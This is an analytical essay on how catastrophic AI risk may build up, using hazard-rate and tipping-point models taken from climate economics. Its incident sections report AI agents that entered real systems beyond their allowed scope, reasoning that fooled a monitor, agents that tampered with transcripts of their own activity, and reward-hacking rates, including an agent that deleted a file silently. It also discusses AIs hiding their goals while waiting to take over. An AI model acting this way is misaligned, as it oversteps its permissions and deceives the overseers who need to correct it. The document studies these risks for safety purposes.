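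People might also lose control before any AI could seize it. One reader of Carlsmith's essay on critical tries thought this was the most likely failure in the near term. As AI became more capable, competition would favor arrangements with less human control, and AIs would gain the ability to take over only later. In this case there would be no edge, or none that anyone could recognize at the time.

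### Models that entered outside systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

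Anthropic was most concerned about a model called Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1 percent of cases. More evidence of realism made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm but didn't significantly change what it did. When a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model abandoned that line of attack every time.

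A model planning to take control later should avoid this kind of behavior, because it reveals a fault and gains the model nothing. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between AIs, and no goal beyond the assigned task. One model stopped when it realized its target was real, and another tried eight times to abandon its task. The incidents look more like recklessness than strategy, and they fit a gradual edge, where people see serious failures before fatal ones.

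The newer models also behaved better. In 150 simulated runs based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The AI that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behavior, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The improvement fits the view that people learn from failures, though Anthropic found no single cause for the original behavior and can't fully explain why it declined.

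Other details fit the sharp-edge view better. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. Mythos 5 was twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its answer was private (27 percent versus 13). Four separate runs of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same real company after mistaking it for the fictional target. The four runs made the same mistake without coordinating, which weakens any defense that relies on copies of a model deciding independently.

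Even a detailed record left room for different readings. Anthropic first reported three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then considered them closer to operational failures because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on those statements. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident involving Mythos 5, in a test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes deception in the institute's findings, so the lack of concealment in Anthropic's four cases is not a general rule.

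None of these incidents could have ended in a takeover, so they can't settle whether danger rises gradually or has a sharp edge. Suppose someone starts at even odds between the two views, and thinks incidents like these were 90 percent likely if danger rises gradually and 80 percent likely if there is a sharp edge further on. They should now give the gradual view a probability of 53 percent. The incidents are weak evidence because the sharp-edge view also allows for any number of recoverable accidents before the edge. The search would also have missed an AI that was waiting to act.

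### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Tests of cheating cover many more models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) in December. It includes a test of "reward hacking", in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

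Among the 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of its runs. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, but it cheated least. This doesn't fit the simplest gradual model, in which more capable AIs behave worse. The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every frontier model it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and concluded that training methods had a substantial effect as well as raw capability.

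A useful measure of danger is how often an AI attempts something harmful multiplied by how likely it is to succeed. If serious attempts became ten times rarer but a hundred times more likely to succeed, the danger would grow tenfold. Gray Swan's figures relate only to how often an AI attempts harm, and only during ordinary tasks.

A cliff-edge model on its own doesn't imply any particular cheating rate. But if misaligned AIs wait to act, we should expect low rates from them as well as from well-aligned AIs. High rates are easier to interpret, because an AI that cheats on 60 percent of routine tasks is hiding its faults poorly, if at all.

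The dispute is over whether low-stakes cheating predicts high-stakes danger. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that it does, and Anthropic has some evidence for it. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit scoring systems, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. This shows that training a model to cheat can lead to much worse behavior, but leaves open whether a model that rarely cheats would behave well if it could take control.

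Corrections can reduce cheating without removing the tendency behind it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Michael Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure. But four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test system. People can learn from mistakes like these, as the gradual view assumes, but a lower count may partly reflect a shift to different kinds of mistakes.

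### Whether waiting would show

An AI that waits for its chance to take over has to keep its goals through training and hide them during tests. Someone who expects a sharp edge would therefore predict that AIs learn to deceive people before they can take over.

The edge could also be gradual. Marks has argued that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study and fix the problem. Early attempts might be visible in the reasoning that models write as they work.

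If researchers found such reasoning in one model but not in its successors, training could have removed the tendency, or the newer models could have learned not to express it. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning doesn't always include all of its thinking, so the transcripts might look the same in both cases.

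## When nobody knows where the edge is

Even a sharp threshold is hard to avoid if nobody knows which capability level it lies at. Each advance carries some chance of crossing it, so a fixed threshold at an unknown level behaves like a risk per unit of progress. Economists have worked out the mathematics for environmental thresholds, such as the amount of warming at which an ice sheet starts to melt unstoppably.

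### From a hidden edge to a risk per step

Let F(c) be the probability, judged before any progress, that the edge lies at or below capability level c. The density f(c) is the rate at which F rises at c. A developer that reaches c safely learns that the edge is higher, which had probability 1 − F(c) at the outset. The probability that it lies in the next short stretch, of length Δ, was about f(c)Δ. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of disaster in that stretch, given safety so far:

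f(c)Δ / (1 − F(c))

The risk per unit of progress is therefore f(c) / (1 − F(c)). This is a hazard rate with capability in place of time.

Suppose the edge is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and a developer has passed 4 safely. Six equally likely units remain, so the chance of disaster between 4 and 5 is 1 in 6. If the developer keeps getting through, the chance rises to 1 in 5 for the next unit and 1 in 4 for the one after. In the formula, f is 0.1 and 1 − F is 0.6 at level 4, so the rate is 1/6 per unit, and it rises to 1/5 by level 5. Adding up the rate from 4 to 5 gives a cumulative hazard of ln(6/5), or about 0.18. The chance of disaster over that unit is therefore 1 − e^(−0.18), or about 1 in 6, the same as the direct count.

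Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, use the same rule for global warming. In their main case, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C of warming since 1900. Starting from about 0.73°C in 2005, another half degree of warming would have a 14 percent chance of crossing it. If the upper limit were 9°C, the chance would be 6 percent. They describe such distributions as guesstimates, and any distribution for AI would be one too.

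The distribution also determines whether a safe passage is reassuring about the next step. The table compares four beliefs about the edge.

| Belief about the edge | Risk from 0 to 1 | Risk from 4 to 5 | Risk from 8 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 10 | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| Half a chance of no edge, otherwise the same | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Same risk at every step | 10% | 10% | 10% |
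| Even odds that it is beyond 9, and 1 in 10 that it is beyond 81 | 10% | 7% | 6% |

The last row uses the formula 1 − F(c) = 9/(9 + c). Someone with this belief is unsure of even the rough scale on which the edge lies, so each safe step suggests that the edge is further off, whereas someone with the first belief should grow more worried with each safe step. A developer's safe record so far doesn't show which belief is right.

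### If the edge stays where it is

*Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) studies an underground reservoir that seawater ruins if the water table falls below some unknown level. The reservoir can be ruined only when the water table falls to a new low, so the monthly hazard rate is the risk per unit of decline multiplied by the speed of decline.

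This model has three consequences for AI. First, speed alone doesn't change the total risk. Going from level 4 to level 5 carries a 1 in 6 chance of disaster whether it takes one month or ten, because a slower developer faces a lower hazard for longer. Second, standing still adds no risk, because the hazard is zero when the speed is zero. Third, a developer who survives a level knows it is safe, and can stay there or return to it later.

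These properties make the best stopping level depend on the starting point. Suppose each further unit of capability is worth 1 and a catastrophe would do 8 units of harm. In the uniform example, the expected loss from further progress at level c is 8/(10 − c) per unit, which exceeds 1 once c is above 2. A developer starting at 0 should therefore stop at 2. A developer already at 4 should stay there, because the expected loss from going further exceeds the gain, and going back would give up capability that is known to be safe. If a catastrophe would do more than 10 units of harm, the developer at 0 should not advance at all. Tsur and Zemel found whole intervals of levels at which it is best to stay, whereas a threshold at a known level leads to a single best stopping point.

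In other environmental models, staying at the same level still carries risk. In *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010), the hazard depends on the current state of a resource. Heavy fishing, for example, can leave a coral reef vulnerable to the next shock for as long as fish are scarce. Years of survival at one level therefore don't prove that level safe. This model includes state risk, unlike the hidden-edge model, which has only transition risk.

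The hidden-edge model also assumes that a developer can only test a level by reaching it. But AI developers have some other ways to test, such as running a new model in a sealed environment before giving it access to anything important. If tests could show that the edge isn't between 4 and 6, the developer could cover those two units without risk. The next two units would then carry chances of 1 in 4 and 1 in 3 of crossing the edge.

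### When safety research moves the edge

Safety research can raise the level of AI capability that people can handle, whereas an aquifer's threshold is fixed by geology, so the risk from AI depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose a developer is at capability level 4, the edge is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 10, and safety research raises it by 0.05 a month wherever it is. If the developer takes five months to reach level 5, the edge rises by 0.25, so the developer gains only 0.75 on it. The chance of disaster is then 0.75/6, or 12.5 percent, compared with 16.7 percent if the edge did not move. Taking ten months cuts the chance to 8.3 percent, and taking twenty cuts it to zero because the edge rises as fast as capability.

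A pause is now beneficial, provided that safety research continues during it. After ten months at level 4, the developer knows that the edge is above 4.5, so it can advance by half a unit without risk. This assumes that the research helps wherever the edge is, but in practice a technique may work on today's models and fail on stronger ones.

Gan treats safety research as knowledge that scales down the hazard of every later advance. Progress then becomes less dangerous as knowledge accumulates, but never entirely safe. Gan also considers knowledge that loses value as models change. If safeguards decay in this way, or attackers learn to get around them, the threshold for catastrophe can fall towards the capability level of a developer that has stopped advancing. Passing a level without catastrophe would then show only that it was safe at the time.

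Staying at the level already reached may be difficult. Lemoine and Traeger point out that warming lags behind emissions, so the climate can cross a threshold after the concentration of carbon dioxide has stopped rising. When they removed this lag from their model, the best policy held the temperature for most of a century at the highest level already reached. With the lag, holding it there for long was no longer optimal. AI is loosely similar. After a developer stops training stronger models, users can still raise the capability frontier by connecting the existing model to new tools, giving it more access and finding better ways to use it.

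### When the harm comes later

Reaching a level without disaster proves that level safe only if crossing the threshold causes disaster immediately. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) separates the moment that triggers a catastrophe from the moment it occurs. The paper compares this to a skater on thin ice, who may have time to turn back between the first crack and the final break. In the paper's model, however, people learn that they have crossed the threshold only when the catastrophe occurs.

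They call the probability that a catastrophe is already on its way, given that it hasn't arrived, the "legacy of the past". Suppose a developer has just taken a step that had probability q of crossing the edge, and everything before it was safe. The delay after a crossing is random, with the same chance of ending in each month and an average length of L months. A crossing then stays hidden for t months with probability e^(−t/L). After t quiet months, the legacy is

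q e^(−t/L) / (1 − q + q e^(−t/L))

The numerator is the chance of having crossed the edge with no sign of it yet. The denominator is that chance plus the chance of not having crossed it. For the step from 4 to 5, q is 1/6, and the legacy falls as follows.

| Quiet months since the step | Average delay 3 months | Average delay 12 months | Average delay 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
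| 6 | 2.6% | 10.8% | 15.3% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 6.9% | 14.1% |
| 24 | under 0.1% | 2.6% | 11.8% |

A year without visible harm is strong evidence of safety if harm usually appears within three months, but very little evidence if it usually takes five years. Nobody knows the typical delay for AI. A model that writes flawed code into thousands of systems might cause trouble within days, while one that influences the training of its successors might not cause any for several model generations.

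Recent progress also leaves a larger legacy than older progress. Suppose two developers have both advanced from 0 to 4 without a catastrophe, one in 48 months and the other in four. The edge is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the average delay is a year. Liski and Salanié's general formula, which adds up the contributions of all the levels passed, gives a legacy of 14 percent for the slow developer and 36 percent for the fast one. The levels were equally dangerous for both, and each developer started with a 40 percent chance of crossing the edge on the way to 4. But if the slow developer had crossed it, the catastrophe would probably have happened by now, so its survival is stronger evidence that it hasn't crossed the edge.

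### What to do about a crossing that may already have happened

Liski and Salanié show that whether a larger legacy calls for more caution depends on whether pulling back would reduce the damage. If it would, the best response to a large enough legacy is to retreat first and return later. In their example of a pandemic that may overwhelm the health system, a government that cares mostly about saving lives starts with a strict lockdown. As the weeks pass without a collapse, it gradually lets infections rise again, eventually to their original level. An AI developer could similarly restrict access to a new model after a fast advance and restore it as months pass without incident.

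If pulling back would make little difference, a larger legacy, meaning a higher chance that a catastrophe is already coming, favors going further. When a catastrophe costs 8 and none is already coming, the developer should stop at 2. If there is a 36 percent chance that a catastrophe of the same size is already coming, further progress can cause a new one only in the other 64 percent of cases. The expected cost per unit of progress falls to 0.64 × 8/(10 − c), and the stopping point rises to about 4.9. The developer takes the benefits while they last, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

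Earlier work found a similar effect when a disaster would destroy everything of value. De Zeeuw and Zemel explain in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* that a constant hazard of such a "doomsday" event makes the future count for less, so people pollute more today. If pollution also raises the hazard, people have a reason to pollute less too, and the overall effect can go either way. When the event instead leaves a damaged world that people still have to live in, de Zeeuw and Zemel's model always favors caution.

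The case for fatalism depends on a triggered catastrophe arriving whatever people do, as in Liski and Salanié's model, where nothing can cancel or slow it. Loss of control over AI may be close to a doomsday event, which could make fatalism look right, but a developer may still be able to shut down an AI that has become able to take control and hasn't yet done so. Building a stronger system could remove that chance. Before accepting fatalism, a developer would need good reason to think that retreat was useless.

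### When an AI hides the crossing

The legacy formula assumes that the chance of harm showing itself is the same every month. This relies on the hazard having no control over its timing, as with a melting ice sheet. A misaligned AI that was waiting for a better opportunity would give no sign in the meantime.

Suppose that half of all crossings produce an AI that waits indefinitely, and the other half lead to disaster after an average of 12 months. After two quiet years, the legacy of the step from 4 to 5 is 10 percent instead of 2.6 percent. The legacy never falls below 1 in 11, about 9 percent, however long the quiet lasts, because quiet is evidence only against the second kind of crossing. Getting below that figure requires another kind of evidence, such as a test that could expose the AI's intentions.

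Crossing the edge might also raise the danger without making disaster certain, as in *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026). In that model, survival is still evidence that the tipping point has not been crossed, but the evidence can be weak. If crossing the edge raises the monthly hazard from 0.5 to 2 percent, a year without disaster lowers the probability of having crossed it only from 16.7 to 14.3 percent, because such a year would be likely even beyond the edge.

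### Going over the edge and coming back

Retreat can work if the process that leads to disaster takes time to become irreversible. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a condition for this in systems where a runaway feedback starts beyond a threshold. Let R be the furthest distance past the threshold, t the time spent beyond it, and d a constant that depends on how quickly the system responds near the threshold. The system recovers if, approximately,

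d R t² ≤ 16

The largest safe overshoot of a threshold shrinks with the square of the time spent beyond it, so staying twice as long cuts the safe overshoot to a quarter. In one model of the Indian monsoon, the rains can fail permanently if the reflectivity of the land and the air above it exceeds about 0.53. An overshoot of 0.02 for 11 units of the model's time did no lasting harm, while an overshoot of 0.03 for 13.3 units shut the monsoon down.

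A large, brief overshoot can therefore be safer than a small, long one. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) show this in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, using a simple model of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north and assuming a threshold of 4°C of warming. When warming peaked 1°C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, the flow collapsed from 9 million cubic meters a second to 2 million. When it peaked 2°C above but settled within 1,150 years, the currents recovered. Returning to the threshold would not have been enough, because the currents recovered only after warming had spent time below it. Slow systems such as ice sheets and these currents could survive centuries of overshoot, but the monsoon and the Amazon forest could survive only years or decades.

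The condition is least reliable for large overshoots, where the time available shrinks faster than the inverse-square law implies, according to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024). Under that law, an overshoot four times as large leaves half as much time, but for large overshoots it could leave as little as a quarter. Random disturbances also make the boundary between safe and unsafe overshoots less sharp, and can tip a system that never crosses its threshold.

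The exact law probably doesn't apply to AI. It assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the system's response, and that the feedback near the threshold has a particular mathematical form. Nobody has shown that either assumption holds for AI. The more general point, that people have to retreat before the runaway process becomes irreversible, does apply.

For an AI developer, retreat would mean withdrawing the model, securing or deleting every copy, and going back to an earlier system that is still safe. It would also mean finding what the model left behind, such as code it wrote, accounts it opened and newer models it helped to train. Stopping work on the next model wouldn't be enough, because the dangerous one would still be running. Retreat gets harder as more companies and public services depend on the model.

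Suppose a model that has crossed the edge takes an average of 12 months to cause irreversible harm, with the same chance in each month. If the developer withdraws it after one month, the chance that the harm comes first is 1 − e^(−1/12), or 8 percent. After six months it is 39 percent. If the average is one month, withdrawing the model after one month is too late 63 percent of the time. AI that speeds up its own development could shorten the time available, as a fast climate system does.

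The developer also has to realize that it should retreat. Suppose tests detect 80 percent of crossings soon enough for the developer to withdraw one month after crossing, and the rest go unnoticed until disaster. If disaster follows a crossing by 12 months on average, the step from 4 to 5 carries a 4.4 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 16.7 percent. Instant withdrawal would lower this only to 3.3 percent, because most of the remaining danger comes from undetected crossings. Detecting 95 percent of crossings, with withdrawal still taking a month, would lower it to 2.1 percent.

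Detection may be the weaker part of a plan to detect danger and retreat, because AI systems, unlike the ocean currents that climate scientists measure, may try to alter the readings. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity, which are among the records a developer would use to decide whether to retreat.

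## Risk that builds up: repeated exposure and lasting damage

Each month of running AI that isn't safe enough may carry its own chance of catastrophe, in addition to the danger of crossing a threshold. AI may also do damage that nobody repairs, which leaves society less able to withstand the next failure.

### How long a risk budget lasts

Suppose people will accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and no more. From P = 1 − e^(−H), that budget allows a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Let the hazard rate depend on L, the number of months by which safety trails the capability frontier:

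h(L) = h₀ × k^L

Here h₀ is the hazard rate at zero lag, and each month of lag multiplies the hazard by k. If capability keeps advancing and the lag stays the same, the budget lasts 0.105/h(L) months. The table is an illustration that assumes h₀ is 0.01 a month, since nobody has measured h₀ or k.

| Lag | Hazard rises 10% per month of lag (k = 1.1) | Hazard doubles (k = 2) | Hazard rises tenfold (k = 10) |
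|---|---|---|---|
| Safety one month ahead | 11.6 months | 21 months | 8.8 years |
| None | 10.5 months | 10.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 1 month | 9.6 months | 5.3 months | 32 days |
| 3 months | 7.9 months | 1.3 months | 8 hours |
| 6 months | 5.9 months | 5 days | 28 seconds |

If hazard doubles with each month of lag, a six-month lag is almost as bad as crossing a sharp threshold, but if hazard rises by 10 percent a month, the same lag uses up the risk budget less than twice as fast as no lag. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a fitted scenario close to the 10 percent case, in which each missing month of safety research raises the hazard at a given capability level by about 9 percent.

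When the curve is gentle, getting ahead reduces the hazard only a little. Making the same budget last two years would require a hazard of about 0.0044 a month. To achieve this, safety has to be 1.2 months ahead of the frontier if hazard doubles with each month of lag, but 8.6 months ahead if it rises by 10 percent.

The lag may also grow. If it starts at zero and grows by half a month every month, the budget lasts 4.4 months in the doubling case and 8.5 months in the gentle case.

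Because the lag is a forecast, a curve like this holds only for a given speed of safety research. If safety researchers suddenly became twice as fast, the forecast lag would halve, but the systems already running would be as dangerous as before.

### The safety range as a line of equal hazard

If a developer defines safety by a maximum hazard rate, the hazard at the top of its safety range is always the same. The top of the range rises as safety research advances.

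Each maximum rate has its own line, and the closer together the lines are, the sharper the edge. Raising the hazard from 0.01 to 0.1 a month takes one month of extra lag if the hazard rises tenfold per month of lag, 3.3 months if it doubles, and 24 months if it rises by 10 percent. The cliff-edge model is the limit as k grows without bound, where the hazard falls to zero for a developer that is even slightly ahead and becomes infinite for one that is even slightly behind.

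Economists have also studied a mixture of the two. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms race while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. The hazard is zero as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, the hazard may jump by a fixed amount and then increases with the firm's distance past the threshold, at a constant or slowing rate. Firms can therefore survive beyond the threshold for a while.

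A firm that has passed the threshold can pause, but it remains in danger until the threshold catches up. If the hazard is proportional to how far the firm is past the threshold, an overshoot twice as large means waiting twice as long at twice the average hazard, so the cumulative hazard is four times as large. For example, if the hazard is 0.01 a month for each month left until the threshold catches up, the chance of disaster during the wait is 4 percent for a three-month shortfall and 16 percent for a six-month one. If crossing the threshold also adds a fixed 0.02 a month to the hazard, these chances rise to 10 and 26 percent.

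### Why a constant lag is only temporary

Growiec and Prettner (2026) apply the survival formula to the indefinite future in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which models what happens to humanity after AI takes over the main decisions. A constant hazard, however small, eventually exhausts any risk budget and makes catastrophe certain. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, the average wait is 100 months.

For people to have a lasting chance of survival, the hazard has to fall fast enough that its sum over time stays finite. If it starts at 0.01 a month and halves every year, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.173, and the chance that catastrophe ever happens is 16 percent. If the hazard doubles with each month that safety lags behind the frontier, safety has to close the gap by one month a year to halve the hazard annually. If the hazard rises by only 10 percent with each month of lag, safety has to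 close the gap by more than seven months a year. In both cases, a constant lag would keep the hazard constant, and its sum would grow without limit.

### Several developers

If a catastrophe at any developer harms everyone, people are exposed to every developer's hazard. The survival probabilities multiply, so the hazard rates add. With three developers at 0.01 a month each, the total is 0.03, and the 10 percent risk budget lasts 3.5 months instead of the 10.5 it would last with one developer. The risk over a year is 30 percent. If one of the three stopped, it would fall to 21 percent.

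How much danger an extra developer adds is uncertain, so Gan tries two assumptions. The first fixes the industry's total hazard and divides it among the labs, which isolates the effect of competition on their behavior. The second fixes the hazard per lab, so each new lab adds to the total.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that only the leader's progress creates hazard and that a rival close behind adds none. This makes sense if all developers face the same unknown danger threshold, because any capability level the leader has passed safely is then safe for its rivals too. Adding the developers' hazards together makes more sense if disasters would come from separate causes, such as one company's training error or the theft of another's model. Developers use similar methods but have different staff and safeguards, so the right model is probably somewhere between the two.

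Differences in lag between developers also matter. If three developers have lags of zero, one and six months, and hazard doubles with each month of lag, their hazards are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.64 a month. The last developer then accounts for 96 percent of the total, and better safety at the other two would barely reduce it. If hazard instead rises by 10 percent per month of lag, the last developer accounts for 46 percent, so improvements at all three are worthwhile.

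### What a safe year shows

People don't know the hazard rate, but they can learn something about it from the fact that no catastrophe has happened. Imagine even odds that the hazard is zero or 5 percent a month. A safe year is certain in the harmless case and has probability e^(−0.6), or 55 percent, in the dangerous one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the dangerous case after a safe year is

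0.55 / (1 + 0.55) = 35 percent

After two safe years the estimate is 23 percent, and after five it is under 5 percent. It falls because people become more confident that they live in the harmless case, not because the world has become safer.

This kind of uncertainty also changes the total risk. Using the average hazard of 2.5 percent a month gives a 78 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. The correct figure is 48 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that catastrophe never happens.

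Those odds assume that only two hazard rates are possible. Engineers often use a rule that doesn't need this assumption. If nothing has failed during E years of operation, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/E a year, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures in E years would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies this rule to space hardware. Showing that a unit's yearly hazard of catastrophic failure is below 0.01 takes about 300 unit-years without such a failure.

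A satellite operator can add up the operating years of many units running at once, but humanity has only one history to observe. By the same rule, a year without an AI catastrophe shows only that the monthly hazard is probably below 0.25, and lowering that limit to 0.01 would take 25 safe years at a constant hazard.

Rising capability makes a safe record less informative, because most of the record comes from weaker systems. If the earlier example keeps its even odds, but the hazard in the dangerous case doubles every six months and reaches 5 percent a month only at the end of the year, the safe year lowers the probability of the dangerous case to 42 percent instead of 35. A longer record hardly helps, since even an unlimited safe past, with the hazard doubling at the same rate throughout, would lower the probability only to 39 percent.

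In this example, the chance of catastrophe also rises, from 14 percent in the first year to about 30 percent in the second, even though a safe first year has made people more optimistic about which case they are in.

Gan's full-speed scenario is more extreme, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months and three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. The chance of getting through the first 15 months safely is 71 percent. Someone who initially thought this scenario and no danger at all were equally likely would still give the scenario a probability of 41 percent after 15 safe months. If the same hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, that probability would be 24 percent.

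Engineers can sometimes estimate the risk of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen, by breaking it down into more common failures. AI researchers could multiply the number of serious incidents per year by the chance that such an incident becomes irreversible. Four incidents a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance each would give a yearly hazard of 0.004. Researchers can count the incidents, but nobody knows how to measure the chance that one becomes irreversible, and that chance may rise as AI becomes more capable.

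### Damage that lasts

In all these calculations, a month without catastrophe leaves the world unchanged. But an AI failure short of catastrophe can leave people poorer, less trusting or less well defended, so that the next failure does more harm.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which one abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligence destroys humanity's future, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions do lasting damage to society's resilience, and eventually a triggering event causes a collapse from which people can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission does little harm by itself.

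Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, and hackers can get into ordinary household devices. Governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and public distrust makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

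A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack. No AI in the story has to be superintelligent or escape its developer's control, so each system could be within its developer's safety range when assessed on its own. The outcome is also broader than an irreversible loss of control over AI, because Kasirzadeh counts any unrecoverable collapse of civilization.

### How the rate of repair sets the permitted lag

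A small model can show when damage of this kind becomes fatal. Let D be the damage that people haven't yet repaired, a the damage AI adds each month, and r the share of D that people repair each month. Then

dD/dt = a − rD

Damage grows until repair balances it, and it settles at a/r. Suppose that society collapses if D reaches a limit K. If a/r is below K, that never happens. If a/r is above K, collapse comes after

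t = −(1/r) ln(1 − rK/a)

months. For illustration, let K be 30 and let each month of lag add one unit of damage a month. The lag here includes the time that laws and institutions need to catch up, as well as technical safety research.

| Share of damage repaired each month | Lag of 2 months | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Collapse after 15 months | After 7.5 months | After 3.8 months |
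| 10% | Never | After 13.9 months | After 4.7 months |
| 20% | Never | Never | After 6.9 months |

Society can tolerate any lag below rK indefinitely. This limit is three months if people repair 10 percent of the damage each month, and six months if they repair 20 percent. Without repair, any lag eventually causes a catastrophe. A constant lag can therefore be safe in this model if repair is fast enough, whereas in the repeated-exposure model it only delays the catastrophe.

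The limit K was an assumption, but a threshold can also arise from the repair process. Kasirzadeh expects a society's capacity for self-correction to shrink as damage builds up. If the monthly repair share starts at 20 percent and falls steadily to zero as damage D approaches 100, total repair is 0.2 × D × (1 − D/100), which is never more than 5 units a month.

| Damage added each month | Level at which damage settles | Sudden extra damage needed to cause collapse |
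|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 11 | 77 |
| 4 | 28 | 45 |
| 4.9 | 43 | 14 |
| 5.1 | Never settles | None |

In each row up to 4.9 units a month, society looks stable, but the largest shock it can survive gets smaller from row to row. Ecologists describe the same pattern. According to *Setting up the physical principles of resilience* (2026), only a powerful shock can tip a highly resilient system into another state, but gradual changes such as lost biodiversity or growing inequality erode that resilience. Above 5 units a month, damage builds up faster than it can be repaired, and society tips without a shock.

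Damage can also seem to be leveling off when it isn't. If AI adds 6 units of damage a month, the total at first grows by 6 units a month, but about two years later, when repair peaks, it grows by only 1 unit a month. Then repair weakens and growth speeds up again. Damage reaches 100 after a little over four years.

Reversing a regime shift is harder than avoiding one, a property that researchers call hysteresis. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) lists it among the typical features of regime shifts. In the model, a society can remain stable with 4.9 units of new damage a month. But if a shock pushes its total damage to 80, it recovers only if new damage falls below 3.2 units a month.

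Lasting damage also raises the hazard rate. Suppose that each month there is a 0.2 percent chance of a shock of at least 45 units and a 2 percent chance of one of at least 14 units. Increasing monthly damage from 4 to 4.9 then eventually makes collapse ten times as likely each month. Because the hazard rate depends on past lags as well as the current one, a developer that catches up on safety may still be working in a more dangerous world than before.

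### Losing influence by degrees

In some accounts, lasting damage doesn't require a triggering event. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups it with Kasirzadeh's account as an alternative to scenarios of sudden takeover.

The argument begins with why institutions serve people today. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxes and citizens' labor. If AI can do most of the work, these needs weaken, and governments have less reason to keep their citizens represented. AI could also give governments much more influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organize. This could happen even if every AI does exactly what its user wants, because competition would still reward companies and governments that rely less on people.

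In the repair model's terms, votes, strikes and consumer spending are the means of repair that people would lose. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI isn't itself a permanent loss, because people may still hold the right to decide, be able to replace the systems, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent once none of these offers a realistic way to reverse it. This is also a threshold, though people might cross it without noticing.

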